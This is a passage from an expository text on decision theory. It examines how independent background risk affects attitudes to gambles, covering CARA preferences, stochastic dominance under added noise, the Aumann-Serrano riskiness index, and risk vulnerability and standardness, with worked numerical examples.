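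Respect for second-order dominance combines aversion to mean-preserving spreads, which concerns gambles with the same mean, with the assumption that better payoffs are never worse. Aversion to mean-preserving spreads alone would allow the rule that subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, because that rule violates second-order dominance only when it compares gambles with different means.

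The fourth axiom most obviously excludes risk neutrality, under which a large fair bet is as good as nothing. It also excludes people who stop caring about risk once they expect to have enough money. Suppose that someone ranks gambles with means below $1,000 by

C_r(X) − 1,000 ln(1 − E[X]/1,000).

Suppose also that she prefers every gamble with a mean of at least $1,000 to all of these, and ranks such gambles by their means alone. Her preferences are continuous, because the second term grows without limit as the mean approaches $1,000. She satisfies risk invariance and respects second-order dominance. A fair bet of c on its own becomes arbitrarily bad for her as c grows, but no fair bet is worse for her than having nothing once a sure $1,000 is added to it. The axiom therefore has to apply with any sure amount added.

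### First-order dominance alone

Respect for second-order dominance rules out the preferences of the many people who buy both insurance and lottery tickets. The 2021 version conjectures that a similar representation holds if preferences are assumed to respect only first-order dominance. The average could then include C_r for negative as well as positive r. A person could therefore seek some risks, avoid others and change her attitude to risk as her expected wealth rises, while still ignoring mean-zero background risk.

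Two special cases have already been proved. If the person maximises expected utility, respects first-order dominance and is risk invariant, she has CARA preferences with a coefficient of either sign. If she is also wealth invariant, the averaging theorem applies, with coefficients of either sign. Both results fit the conjectured form, with v constant in one case and affine in the other.

The general case needs a different proof because first-order dominance never ranks two different gambles with the same mean. If X is at least as likely as Y to exceed every threshold and more likely to exceed some, X has the higher mean. Adding a mean-zero background risk leaves the two means equal, so it cannot produce a ranking either. The step that counts mean-zero risks in unit bets therefore has no dominance ranking to start from.

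Comparisons across means still exclude many rules. For example, the mean plus 0.0001 times the third central moment satisfies risk invariance because it is additive. Under this rule, a gamble that pays −$100 or $100 with probability 0.45 each and otherwise nothing has a value of zero. Raising the middle payoff from nothing to $10 increases the mean by $1 but makes the third central moment −26,928, so the value falls to −$1.69. Proving the conjecture would require showing that comparisons of this kind exclude every rule outside the proposed family. The question appears to be still open.

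In the version of the paper that *Econometrica* published in 2024, Mu and colleagues instead require invariance to every independent background risk. Combining this with betweenness leads to the two-coefficient rules described in the last section. The published version has no separate theorem on mean-zero risks, and its Theorem 5 is now the result about combined choices. Its results are consistent with the earlier theorem but do not replace it, because they characterise only wealth-invariant preferences and so exclude people whose risk aversion changes with expected wealth.

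## How the tails of the background risk limit what is possible

So far every gamble and background risk has been bounded. Many standard models of income, investment returns and insurance claims set no limit on losses, and a CARA decision maker may then have no finite certainty equivalent. Which preferences can ignore background risk therefore depends on the tails of the risks she might bear, that is, on how quickly the probability of outcomes falls as they become more extreme.

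The Laplace distribution illustrates the problem. It is symmetric, and its density is proportional to exp(−|x|/λ), so the chance of losing more than L dollars is ½exp(−L/λ). Its standard deviation is √2 times the scale λ. For a Laplace risk Z centred on zero,

C_r(Z) = (1/r) ln(1 − r²λ²)

as long as r is positive and rλ is below 1. With r = 0.001, the certainty equivalent is −$287.68 when λ is $500 and −$1,660.73 when λ is $900. When λ reaches $1,000, it is minus infinity. From that point on, the disutility of a loss, which is proportional to exp(rL), grows at least as fast as the probability of the loss falls. She would rather lose any sure amount than bear this risk, although its standard deviation is only $1,414.

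### When every C_r is finite

In the 2021 version of their paper, Mu and colleagues extend the averaging theorem to the set of all gambles for which C_r is finite at every finite r. This set includes normal and Poisson distributions but not the Laplace distribution. A rule for valuing these gambles respects first-order dominance and adds up over independent gambles exactly when it is an average of C_r over a bounded range of r. The average can no longer put any weight on the worst or best outcome, because a normal gamble has no worst or best outcome.

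The range has to be bounded because C_r can fall very quickly as r rises. Suppose someone measures money in thousands of dollars and puts half her weight on r = 1, a quarter on r = 2, an eighth on r = 3 and so on. Her average coefficient is 2, so a normal risk with variance σ² costs her σ². Now suppose she faces a Poisson-distributed number of accidents with mean 1, each costing $1,000. Then C_r is −(exp(r) − 1)/r. With each step in r, the weight halves but the size of C_r eventually grows by a factor of nearly e (about 2.718), so her average C_r is minus infinity.

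Every surviving rule values a normal gamble at its mean minus half the average coefficient times its variance. The person with half her weight on r = 0.001 and half on r = 0.01 would assign a value of −$23.28 to a normal gamble with the same mean ($10) and standard deviation ($110) as the coin toss. A CARA decision maker with r = 0.0055 would value every normal gamble exactly as she does, so an analyst who observed only choices between normal gambles could not tell the two apart.

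### Why thicker tails leave only the mean

Suppose the decision maker must also be able to value Laplace risks. In *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018) consider all gambles X whose moments are all finite (E[|X|ⁿ] < ∞ for every whole number n). They prove that the mean is the only certainty equivalent on this set that respects first-order dominance and is additive over independent gambles.

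The proof relies on the fact that if X has a higher mean than Y, some independent, thick-tailed background risk Z makes X + Z first-order dominate Y + Z. A bounded background risk can do this only if every CARA decision maker prefers X. Unless X and Y have the same distribution, no independent background risk can produce dominance without X having the higher mean. The philosopher Christian Tarsney independently found examples of the same effect.

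A proof by Fritz and colleagues uses Laplace noise and shows why the tails matter. The gap between the chances that X + Z and Y + Z exceed a threshold y is again

∫ D(x) h(y − x) dx.

Here D(x) is the same gap for X and Y at x, and h is the density of the noise. The total area under D is E[X] − E[Y], so if h were flat over the range of the two gambles, the integral would have the same sign as the difference in means. The density therefore has to be nearly flat over that range at every threshold y, however far out. Normal noise with variance V gives D(x) a weight close to exp(xy/V), which becomes steeper without limit as y moves away from zero. With Laplace noise, the weight is proportional to exp(x/λ) when y is above all the outcomes and exp(−x/λ) when y is below them, and it is no steeper at the thresholds in between. The thresholds correspond to CARA decision makers with every possible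 coefficient under normal noise, but only to coefficients between −1/λ and 1/λ under Laplace noise. As λ grows, these coefficients all approach zero, where only the mean counts.

We compare the original coin toss, which wins $120 or loses $100, with not betting. The background risk is Laplace with λ = $1,000.

| Amount | Chance of ending below it without the toss | With the toss |
|---|---|---|
| −$5,000 | 0.3369% | 0.3356% |
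| −$1,000 | 18.39% | 18.32% |
| $0 | 50.00% | 49.55% |
| $1,000 | 81.61% | 81.31% |
| $5,000 | 99.663% | 99.658% |

For every amount, including very large losses, accepting the toss lowers the chance of ending below it. For amounts of −$100 or less, accepting multiplies that chance by E[exp(−X/1,000)], which is 0.99605. This is the same number that made the toss's certainty equivalent positive for a CARA decision maker with r = 0.001.

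Pomatto and colleagues allow gambles with thick tails, so they cannot always use Laplace noise. They build Z by adding a random number of extra independent terms to a normal variable. That number is usually zero, so Z can be arbitrarily close to normal, and the extra terms give it thick tails. For an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10, their example is about 99% normal and has a standard deviation of $3,525. Laplace noise needs a standard deviation of only about $85 for the same gamble.

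One background risk can also work for many comparisons at once, because adding further independent noise preserves dominance. For any finite list of gambles with finite moments and different means, there is a Z that makes everyone who respects first-order dominance rank them by their means. Pomatto and colleagues apply this to auctions and similar mechanisms. If truthful reporting is strictly best for risk-neutral participants, the designer can add suitable noise to the payments to make it best for participants with any increasing utility function (as long as their expected utilities are finite), without changing expected revenue. However, risk-averse participants may prefer to stay out unless they are compensated for the noise.

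The result about certainty equivalents now follows. As with bounded noise, additivity cancels C(Z), so C(X) is at least C(Y) whenever E[X] exceeds E[Y]. Comparing X with sure amounts just above and just below its mean then shows that C(X) equals the mean.

Nearly the same argument applies to a person who ignores only mean-zero background risk and may respond to changes in wealth. Subtracting a constant from Z gives it a mean of zero and preserves the dominance. If she respects first-order dominance, she must like X + Z at least as much as Y + Z, and so, by risk invariance, X at least as much as Y. If her preferences are also continuous and she prefers more sure money to less, she ranks all gambles with finite moments by their means alone. The separable preferences of the last section therefore cannot extend to all these gambles. A risk-averse person can satisfy risk invariance and respect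 dominance only if risk invariance covers a narrower set of risks.

### How far the result extends

The collapse to the mean happens even without very heavy tails. Fritz and colleagues show that it occurs on the set of gambles for which C_r is finite when r is close enough to zero, where "close enough" may differ from one gamble to another. This set includes every Laplace risk.

They also prove it for the set of gambles with a finite pth moment, E[|X|^p], for any fixed p of at least 1. A higher p requires thinner tails. A gamble's tails may now be too thick for adding Laplace noise to settle the comparison, so the proof uses a different argument. If some rule valued an unbounded gamble above its mean, the excess would have to come from rare, large prizes. Adding independent copies and averaging out the ordinary outcomes produces gambles whose excess grows without limit but whose prizes become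 so rare that a single gamble with a finite pth moment dominates them all, and that gamble would need an infinite value.

If p is below 1, no certainty equivalent works. The gamble in the St Petersburg paradox pays 2ⁿ dollars with probability 2⁻ⁿ for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. If we cap its payout at 2ᵐ dollars, its mean is m + 1 dollars, and the rule must value the capped gamble at that mean. The uncapped gamble dominates every capped version, so no finite value is high enough.

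| Gambles that the rule must value | Certainty equivalents that respect first-order dominance and add up |
|---|---|
| Bounded | Averages of C_r over any coefficients, including infinite ones |
| C_r finite for every finite r | Averages of C_r over a bounded range |
| C_r finite for r near zero | The mean |
| All moments finite | The mean |
| Finite pth moment, p at least 1 | The mean |
| Finite pth moment, p below 1 | None |
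| All gambles | None |

Fritz and colleagues extend the mean beyond these sets, to some gambles that have no mean in the usual sense. For each x, they subtract the chance of losing more than x from the chance of winning more than x, and then integrate over x. When the result is finite, it respects dominance and is additive. It equals the centre of every symmetric distribution, however heavy the tails, because the two tails cancel.

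### Disliking spreads without respecting dominance

These results assume that the decision maker respects first-order dominance. If she instead only has to dislike mean-preserving spreads, she can penalize the risk in bounded, mean-zero gambles using any average of the unit-bet counts N_r from the last section. With thicker tails, the only count that can still work is N_0, the variance.

The reason is again that noise can settle comparisons. If X and Y have the same mean and X has the lower variance, Pomatto and colleagues show that some independent Z makes X + Z second-order dominate Y + Z. (Guan, Zou and Hu (2026), in *Moment inequalities for higher-order (inverse) stochastic dominance*, extend this to higher-order dominance and higher moments.) Someone who dislikes spreads and values independent gambles additively must therefore charge at least as much for Y as for X. On the set of gambles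 with all moments finite, her certainty equivalent has to be

C(X) = E[X] − k Var(X),

with k not negative.

Whitmeyer (2026), in *Two Moments for Risk-Monotone Additive Statistics*, characterizes the additive certainty equivalents that do not increase under a mean-preserving spread, for gambles with a finite pth moment. If p is between 1 and 2, the only one is the mean. If p is 2 or more, they are the mean minus any non-negative multiple of the variance. The result for p = 2 answers a question that Fritz and colleagues had left open.

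For bounded, mean-zero risks, the noise argument shows that a risk with a higher variance never has a lower charge. Two risks with the same variance must also have the same charge. If their charges differed, we could take many copies of each, so that the difference in total charge exceeded the charge for one small extra risk. Adding that extra risk to the side with the lower charge would give that side the higher variance but still the lower charge, which is impossible. Since variances and charges both add when risks are combined, the charge is k times the variance.

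Whitmeyer rules out an additional charge for the extreme outcomes of unbounded risks. If a risk did carry such a charge, one could replace its moderate outcomes with their average and leave the extreme ones alone. The resulting risk could have an arbitrarily small pth moment and still carry nearly all of the additional charge. Adding up infinitely many such risks, each much smaller than the one before, would then give a risk with a finite pth moment and an infinite charge.

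When p is below 2, the set includes risks with infinite variance. For example, a symmetric risk could take the values ±2ⁿ with combined probability proportional to 2^(−1.5n), for n = 1, 2, 3, …. Its outcomes have a finite average size but infinite variance. Replacing all outcomes beyond some size with zero gives a bounded risk, and the original is a mean-preserving spread of it. The bounded risk's variance grows without limit as the cut-off rises, so any positive k would again make the charge for the original infinite.

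A mean-variance rule with positive k violates first-order dominance. In the earlier example, where the decision maker refused a free ticket with a 1% chance of winning $10,000, k was 0.0005. With that k, the ticket is worth $3.76 if the prize is only $500 and $5.05 if it is $1,010. Beyond that, a bigger prize makes the ticket worth less. At $2,020 it is worth nothing, and with any larger prize the decision maker would pay to avoid it. A smaller k raises this threshold but doesn't remove it, because a ticket that wins g dollars with probability p is worth less than nothing whenever g exceeds 1/[k(1 − p)].

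On gambles with finite moments, a person who dislikes spreads and satisfies additivity must therefore either be risk-neutral or subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean. If she subtracts the variance term, she will sometimes turn down a chance to win money with no risk of loss. The variance rule is much easier to defend when the gambles are close to normal, since it then nearly coincides with CARA.

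### Small favourable gambles

The results so far show that some background risk can make a gamble dominant, but not how much is enough. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2024) gives an easily checked condition that compares the riskiness of the gamble with the thickness of the background risk's left tail.

They measure riskiness with an index that Robert Aumann and Roberto Serrano proposed in 2008. For a gamble X with a positive mean and some chance of a loss, the index R(X) is the positive number that solves

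E[exp(−X/R(X))] = 1.

A CARA decision maker with coefficient 1/R(X) is indifferent between taking the gamble and refusing it. Those with higher coefficients refuse it and those with lower ones accept. The index R(X) is in dollars and doubles when the stakes double. It is about $602 for the original coin toss and about $110 for an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10. If a gamble has mean m and no gain or loss larger than M, its index is at most M²/m.

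Let the background risk W have a density g that is positive everywhere and eventually decreasing. Its exponential size S(W) is 1 divided by the highest value of g'/g. S(W) is large when the density rises gradually from the left, so that large losses are not much less likely than moderate ones. For a Laplace risk with scale parameter λ, S(W) equals λ. By the theorem, W + X first-order dominates W whenever R(X) is at most S(W).

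The proof uses the distribution of W to define a utility function. Let G(a) be the chance that W is at most a. If the decision maker accepts X, her chance of ending with at most a is E[G(a − X)], and dominance requires that this never exceed G(a). This is the same as requiring that an expected-utility maximiser with no background risk and the utility function u(x) = −G(−x) would accept X at every level of wealth. This maximiser's absolute risk aversion at x is g'(−x)/g(−x), which is never above 1/S(W). By Pratt's theorem, she accepts every gamble that a CARA decision maker with coefficient 1/S(W) accepts, which includes X when R(X) is at most S(W). The bound cannot be improved, because if S(W) is below some number s, there is a favourable gamble with an index of at most s that W does not make dominant.

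Mu and colleagues calculate how large the standard deviation of the background risk must be for this condition to hold:

| Even chance of winning or losing | Laplace | Logistic | Normal, with a floor on wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $11 or $10 | $156 | $200 | $3,318 |
| $55 or $50 | $778 | $998 | $7,421 |
| $110 or $100 | $1,557 | $1,997 | $10,498 |
| $550 or $500 | $7,784 | $9,983 | $23,525 |
| $1,100 or $1,000 | $15,568 | $19,967 | $33,361 |

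The logistic distribution is bell-shaped like the normal, but its tails fall exponentially, like those of the Laplace distribution. The figures in the normal column assume that mean wealth is $100,000 and that any outcome below zero counts as zero, for example because the person can declare bankruptcy. Without this floor, no amount of normal background risk would be enough, because the ratio g'/g increases without limit in the left tail. With the floor, only the part of the distribution near or above zero matters. The required variance is then R(X) times the sum of mean wealth and the largest win, so for the smallest gamble the standard deviation is the square root of about 110 × 100,011.

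Many people bear risks of this size. Mu and colleagues estimate that the value of $100,000 invested in an index fund of large American companies has a standard deviation of about $1,000 over a day and $15,000 over a year. Even the daily risk would be enough for the two smallest gambles if it had a Laplace or logistic distribution.

Yet many people refuse small favourable gambles. Someone with enough background risk can't do this while both respecting first-order dominance and taking her background risk into account. Violating dominance means sometimes preferring an option with a lower chance of exceeding every amount of money, which few theories allow. Mu and colleagues therefore conclude that people who refuse such gambles frame narrowly, meaning that they evaluate the gamble without considering the other risks they bear.

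This conclusion is stronger than an earlier criticism of expected utility. Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that if a risk-averse expected-utility maximiser refuses an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 at every wealth below $300,000, she must also refuse an even chance of winning $12 million or losing $2,000 at any wealth below $290,000. Some responded by adopting theories in which people remain averse to small risks, such as prospect theory, which gives losses more weight than gains and distorts probabilities. But these theories also respect first-order dominance, so the table applies to them. With standard parameter values for prospect theory, far less background risk is enough. A person who combines her risks accepts the $11 or $10 bet once the standard deviation reaches about $61 with a Laplace distribution, $46 with a logistic and $43 with a normal, and this result doesn't require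 a floor on wealth.

### How CARA decision makers can still refuse

CARA preferences seem to contradict the theorem. A CARA decision maker with r = 0.01 values an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10 at −5 cents, so she would reject it, and independent background risk is not supposed to affect her choice. But if she bears a Laplace risk with a standard deviation of $156, accepting the bet makes her more likely to end up with more than any given amount.

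The Aumann-Serrano index, R(X), resolves the conflict. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion r refuses the bet X because r is greater than 1/R(X). Laplace noise with scale λ makes the bet dominant only if λ is at least R(X). Together, these conditions imply that rλ is greater than 1, so her expected utility under the background risk is minus infinity, with or without the bet. Expected utility therefore cannot rank the two positions, and the claim that background risk leaves her choice unchanged has no meaning.

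The same holds for every background risk that meets Mu and colleagues' condition. The density at a loss of a dollars is at least g(0)exp(−a/S(W)), and the disutility exp(ra) grows at least as fast as this bound falls whenever r is at least 1/S(W). A CARA decision maker with a coefficient below 1/R(X) accepts the bet anyway, so her choice does not conflict with dominance either.

The same explanation applies to the other risk-averse preferences that ignore background risk. Suppose a person ranks gambles by an average of C_r over different coefficients r, or by such an average plus an increasing function of the mean. If she refuses a favourable gamble X, then C_r(X) is negative for some of the coefficients in her average, and those coefficients are above 1/R(X). A background risk with tails thick enough to make X dominant is therefore infinitely bad for her as well.

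Cutting off the tails would avoid infinite values. Suppose gains and losses from the Laplace risk with a standard deviation of $156 cannot exceed $1 million. All the certainty equivalents are then finite, and the person with r = 0.01 again values the bet at −5 cents. Accepting it is no longer dominant, because her worst possible loss rises from $1,000,000 to $1,000,010. But accepting still improves her chance of exceeding any given amount, except amounts within about $11 of the $1 million loss. About 99% of the expectation E[exp(−rW)] comes from losses within $5,000 of the limit, and the probability of such a loss is less than 10⁻³⁹⁰⁰.

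Mu and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone would refuse a very favourable small gamble because of its effect on the worst possible outcome. This is a reason to doubt that a coefficient as high as 0.01 describes how someone treats risks to her total wealth, even if it fits her choices between small gambles. Lower coefficients avoid this problem for a much wider range of risks. A CARA decision maker with r = 0.00001 accepts the bet, and her certainty equivalent for a Laplace background risk is finite as long as the risk's standard deviation is below about $141,000.

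## Utility functions for which background risk does matter

Many economists think that background risk should make a person less willing to bear other risks, even if it is independent of them and averages zero.

Someone who might lose her job has a reason to keep her savings out of shares, even if her employer's fortunes are unrelated to the stock market. If she loses her job, she will have to live on her savings, and a loss on her shares would hurt far more than usual. With CARA preferences, this risk to her job would not affect how much she invests in shares.

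### How one risk discourages another

Background risk does matter under logarithmic utility. A person with this utility function and $10,000 values the coin toss (win $120 or lose $100) at $9.40. If she also has an even, independent chance of gaining or losing $5,000, she values the toss at $8.99. The difference is small because the toss is small. If she could choose the scale of the bet, she would take 8.33 times the original toss without the background risk, putting $833 at risk. With the background risk, she would take 5.00 times the toss, which is 40% less.

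To see where this comes from, let r(x) be her absolute risk aversion at wealth x. A background risk Z gives her a derived utility function, whose coefficient at wealth w is

r_Z(w) = −E[u''(w + Z)]/E[u'(w + Z)] = E[u'(w + Z) r(w + Z)]/E[u'(w + Z)].

With the background risk, her coefficient of absolute risk aversion is an average of her coefficients at the levels of wealth she may end up with, weighted by marginal utility. With logarithmic utility, the coefficient is 0.0002 at $5,000 and about 0.000067 at $15,000. Marginal utility is three times as high at $5,000, so that level gets three-quarters of the weight and the average is 0.000167, compared with 0.0001 without the background risk. For small gambles, she behaves like someone with a sure $6,000.

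Two features of logarithmic utility raise the average. Her coefficient is a convex function of wealth, so it rises more when she loses $5,000 than it falls when she gains $5,000. Even an unweighted average would be 0.000133. Her coefficient also decreases with wealth, so the extra weight on low wealth goes to the outcome where she is most risk-averse. Any utility function whose absolute risk aversion is decreasing and convex has both features, so any mean-zero background risk makes people with such a function at least as averse to other independent risks as they would be without it. Under CARA, the coefficient is the same at every level of wealth, so averaging leaves it unchanged.

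### Why risk aversion is not enough

Background risk can also make a risk-averse person more willing to take a bet, as with the earlier kinked utility function, where each dollar below the kink counts twice as much as a dollar above it. At the kink, an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10 is as bad as a sure loss of $2.25, so she rejects it. If she already bears an independent, even chance of winning or losing $100, the small bet can no longer move her across the kink. The bet is then worth its mean of 50 cents to her, so she accepts it.

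Her absolute risk aversion is concentrated at a single point, and background risk moves her away from it. Requiring risk aversion to fall with wealth would exclude her utility function, but background risk could still matter. Someone whose coefficient is 0.001 below $10,000 and zero above it values the coin toss at $3.96 when she has $9,500. If she also stands to win or lose $1,000 on an independent toss, the value rises to $5.07, because she now has an even chance of being in the range where she is risk-neutral.

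The formula for r_Z gives an exact condition. Background risk raises the coefficient at w if the average of u'(w + Z)[r(w + Z) − r(w)] is not negative. For this to hold for every Z with mean zero, the expression being averaged must never fall below its own tangent at w:

u'(x)[r(x) − r(w)] ≥ u'(w)r'(w)(x − w), for all w and x.

Huang and Stapleton (2015), in *Higher Order Risk Vulnerability*, prove a general version of this result, and show that it is enough to check background risks with two outcomes. They also give simpler tests. For a small background risk with variance σ², the coefficient changes by about

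½σ²(r'' − 2rr').

The condition r'' ≥ 2rr' is therefore necessary at every level of wealth. If r is decreasing, the condition r'' ≥ rr' is sufficient. Both right-hand sides are negative when r is positive and decreasing, so r can be slightly concave in places and still satisfy both conditions.

The necessary condition is related to the earlier test for ignoring background risk, which required u'''/u' to stay constant as wealth varies. This ratio equals r² − r', and its slope is 2rr' − r''. A small mean-zero background risk thus makes a person more risk-averse where the ratio falls with wealth, and less risk-averse where the ratio rises with wealth. CARA and quadratic functions both lie on the boundary because their ratios are constant, at r² for CARA and zero for quadratic functions.

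Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025), in *Outside options and risk attitude*, sum up the literature on background risk as "it depends". They find a more predictable effect for fallbacks that a person can choose after learning how a gamble turned out, such as declaring bankruptcy. They prove that access to such a fallback always makes an expected-utility maximiser less risk-averse.

### Vulnerability, properness and standardness

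Economists have proposed three conditions that rule out responses like that of the person with the kink. Each requires that a gamble someone would refuse on its own stay unattractive when they also bear an independent background risk. The conditions differ in which background risks they cover.

Risk vulnerability covers every background risk with a mean of zero or less. *Risk Vulnerability and the Tempering Effect of Background Risk* (Gollier and Pratt, 1996) introduced the concept and showed that when a utility function is risk vulnerable, such a background risk also reduces the demand for risky assets. A sure loss counts as a background risk with a negative mean, so risk vulnerability requires both the tangent condition and decreasing or constant absolute risk aversion.

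Properness, which John Pratt and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 1987, covers every background risk that the person would refuse, including some with positive means. It requires that, for independent gambles X and Y and any initial wealth w, if w + X and w + Y are each no better than w, then w + X + Y is no better than w + Y. In the full definition, w may be random, as long as it is independent of both gambles. When w is certain, the condition is called fixed-wealth properness.

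A background risk that raises expected marginal utility makes a small loss of wealth more painful. Kimball (1993), in *Standard Risk Aversion*, calls a utility function standard if every such risk also makes every undesirable independent gamble more painful. He proves that an increasing, concave utility function is standard exactly when its absolute risk aversion and absolute prudence both decrease with wealth. Absolute prudence, −u'''/u'', measures how strongly uncertainty about future income leads a person to save. Logarithmic utility is standard because, at wealth x, its absolute risk aversion is 1/x and its absolute prudence is 2/x.

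| Condition | Background risks covered | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk vulnerability | Mean of zero or less | Decreasing r with r'' ≥ rr' is sufficient |
| Properness | Any that she would refuse | Decreasing and convex r is sufficient |
| Standardness | Any that raise expected marginal utility | Decreasing r and decreasing prudence are necessary and sufficient |

Standardness implies properness, and properness implies vulnerability, because each condition covers all the risks that the weaker ones cover. A risk-averse person refuses every risk with a mean of zero or less. If her absolute risk aversion is decreasing, every risk she refuses also raises her expected marginal utility. This is because −u' is then more concave than u, so any risk that lowers the average of u also lowers the average of −u'.

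A short calculation shows why Kimball's two properties make mean-zero background risk discouraging. Let ψ(w) be the sure loss that would raise marginal utility as much as the background risk does, so that E[u'(w + Z)] = u'(w − ψ(w)). Differentiating and dividing gives

r_Z(w) = r(w − ψ(w)) × (1 − ψ'(w)).

The loss ψ is positive, so decreasing risk aversion makes the first factor at least r(w). Decreasing prudence means that ψ shrinks as wealth rises, so the second factor is at least 1. For the person with logarithmic utility who has $10,000 and faces the $5,000 background risk, ψ is $2,500. The first factor is her coefficient of risk aversion at $7,500, which is 0.000133. The second factor is 1.25, so the product is again 0.000167.

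Most utility functions in common use satisfy all three conditions. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1989), in *The Impact of Risk Sharing on Efficient Decision*, note that fixed-wealth properness holds for utility functions with linear risk tolerance, where risk tolerance is 1/r. These include the logarithmic, power and exponential functions, and economists call them HARA functions, for hyperbolic absolute risk aversion. (Quadratic functions also have linear risk tolerance, but theirs falls with wealth, so they fail.)

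### Mixtures of exponentials

Familiar utility functions behave alike because they are mixtures of CARA utility functions with different coefficients. Gollier and Kimball (2017), in *New Methods in the Classical Economics of Uncertainty*, describe the utility functions whose successive derivatives alternate in sign as mixtures of this kind. Logarithmic utility, for example, is a mixture of infinitely many CARA functions. A background risk Z multiplies the part with coefficient r by E[exp(−rZ)]. If Z has mean zero, this factor grows with r, so the background risk increases the relative weight of the more risk-averse parts.

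Background risk can greatly change how a person values a gamble, even when it only rescales each part of her utility function. The earlier utility function, for example, adds two exponentials, with coefficients 0.001 and 0.01. A person with this function and $1,000 values the coin toss at $3.96. Adding an independent, even chance of winning or losing $1,000 multiplies the less cautious part by 1.54 and the more cautious part by about 11,000, so she now values the coin toss at −$20.59.

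Favourable background risks can have the opposite effect, because E[exp(−rZ)] can fall as r rises if Z has a high enough mean. *Complete monotonicity, background risk, and risk aversion* gives sufficient conditions for a background risk to raise a mixture's coefficient and sufficient conditions for it to lower it.

### Making an existing background risk worse

The three conditions concern the addition of an independent risk, and they do not guarantee that a person becomes more cautious whenever a background risk she already bears gets worse. Suppose that, apart from the coin toss, the person with logarithmic utility is equally likely to have $5,000 or $45,000. She values the toss at $8.90. If the better outcome falls to $15,000, she is worse off, but her valuation rises to $8.99. The fall raises her marginal utility in the better outcome, which gives that outcome more weight in the average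 that determines her coefficient. She is still much less risk-averse there than in the worse outcome, so the average falls.

Louis Eeckhoudt, Christian Gollier and Harris Schlesinger found in 1996 what it takes to exclude such cases. As Freeman restates their result, every first-order worsening of the background risk increases risk aversion exactly when some number λ satisfies

−u'''(y)/u''(y) ≥ λ ≥ −u''(x)/u'(x), for all x and y.

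Prudence at any level of wealth must therefore be at least as high as risk aversion at any other level. Logarithmic utility meets this requirement only if the highest possible wealth is no more than twice the lowest. CARA meets it over any range of wealth, with λ equal to r. For second-order worsenings, a similar inequality must also hold with −u''''/u''' in place of prudence.

### Does the more cautious person stay more cautious?

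Background risk can also change how two people compare in risk aversion. Richard Kihlstrom, David Romer and Steve Williams (1981) and David Nachman (1982) asked when a person who is more risk-averse than another remains so once both face the same independent background risk.

Background risk can make the more risk-averse of two people value a gamble more highly than the other does. Suppose Bob's utility is linear up to $10,500 and has a constant coefficient of absolute risk aversion of 0.001 above that. Ann's utility is the same, except that every dollar above $10,000 adds half as much as it does for Bob, so she is more risk-averse. With $10,000 each and no background risk, Ann values the coin toss at −$20 and Bob values it at $10. If each also has an independent, even chance of winning or losing $1,000, Ann values the toss at $8.60 and Bob at $7.73. Both are cautious about the toss only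 if they win the $1,000, and Ann gives that outcome less weight because an extra dollar there adds half as much to her utility as to Bob's.

Kihlstrom, Romer and Williams showed that independent background risk preserves the order if at least one of the two people has absolute risk aversion that never increases with wealth. This follows from the averaging formula. Ann's marginal utility falls faster than Bob's as wealth rises, so her average gives more weight to low wealth. If Bob's coefficient never increases with wealth, using Ann's weights instead of his cannot lower the average of his coefficients, and replacing his coefficients with hers raises it further. If Ann's coefficient is the one that never increases, the same two steps work in reverse order. A CARA decision maker's coefficient is constant, so independent background risk cannot change the order between her and someone who is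 more, or less, risk-averse than she is at every level of wealth.

### A different neutral risk for each utility function

People who respond to independent background risk may still ignore risks of another kind. Franke, Schlesinger and Stapleton (2013), in *Risk-Taking-Neutral Background Risk*, identify them for HARA utility. Let risk tolerance at wealth x be A + Bx, with B not zero, and let the background risk be

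z(x) = (k + ε)(A/B + x),

where k is a constant and ε has mean zero and is independent of x. Franke and colleagues require 1 + k + ε to be positive. Adding this risk multiplies A + Bx by 1 + k + ε, and because HARA utility is a power of A + Bx (or its logarithm), expected utility changes only in scale or by a constant. The person's choices stay the same, although she may be much worse off.

For logarithmic utility A is zero, so the neutral risks are those that gain or lose a percentage of final wealth. Suppose the person with $10,000 has an even chance of gaining or losing half her final wealth. The coin toss is still worth $9.40 to her. The fixed $5,000 risk is the same size as this neutral risk if she refuses the toss, but larger if she takes the toss and loses, and smaller if she wins. Franke and colleagues use this comparison to explain why investors with decreasing absolute risk aversion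 in the HARA class buy fewer risky assets when they bear an independent background risk.

As B approaches zero, HARA utility approaches CARA. If ε and k are scaled to keep the neutral risk the same size, that risk depends less on x as B shrinks, and in the limit it is an ordinary independent risk. Ignoring independent risks under CARA is therefore a special case of a property that all HARA functions have.

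Franke and colleagues also use neutral risks to prove a theorem that Jan Mossin published in 1968. If an investor with HARA utility can rebalance her portfolio next year, and next year's returns are independent of this year's, she should choose this year's portfolio as if she were going to put everything into the safe asset next year. The theorem holds because the risk she will actually take next year depends on her wealth at that time in exactly the way that makes it neutral.

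### Preferences over mean and variance

Analysts often assume that people care only about the mean and standard deviation of their wealth. Eichner and Wagener (2003), in *Variance Vulnerability, Background Risks, and Mean-Variance Preferences*, call such a person variance vulnerable if she takes less risk when the variance of an independent background risk rises.

Whether she does depends on how she penalizes risk. A person who subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean ignores background risk. If she instead subtracts a fifth of the standard deviation, she values the coin toss at −$12 on its own. With an independent background risk whose standard deviation is $1,000, taking the toss raises the total standard deviation by only about $6, and she values it at $8.79. She is variance vulnerable only if each additional unit of variance increases her penalty by more when she already bears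 a lot of variance.

Eichner and Wagener show that, with independent background risks, this approach agrees with expected utility only if all the risks are normally distributed. In that case, either standardness or convex absolute risk aversion is sufficient for variance vulnerability. Temperance, a property of the fourth derivative of utility that also appears in the theory of risk vulnerability, is necessary. With normal risks, CARA preferences rank options by their mean minus a multiple of their variance, so CARA is again the boundary case in which independent background risk doesn't affect choices.

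### When other theories predict the opposite

Quiggin proved that outside expected utility, bearing one risk often makes another more acceptable. For example, suppose a person values a gamble at the expected value of the worse of two independent draws from it. This is rank-dependent utility with linear utility for money and extra weight on bad outcomes.

The worse of two draws from the coin toss is −$100 with probability 3/4, so she values the toss at −$45. If her income is uncertain, with any gain or loss up to $1,000 equally likely and independent of the toss, the toss is worth $4.17 to her, and she accepts it.

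The reason is that for any two draws (X, Z) and (X′, Z′),

min(X + Z, X′ + Z′) ≥ min(X, X′) + min(Z, Z′).

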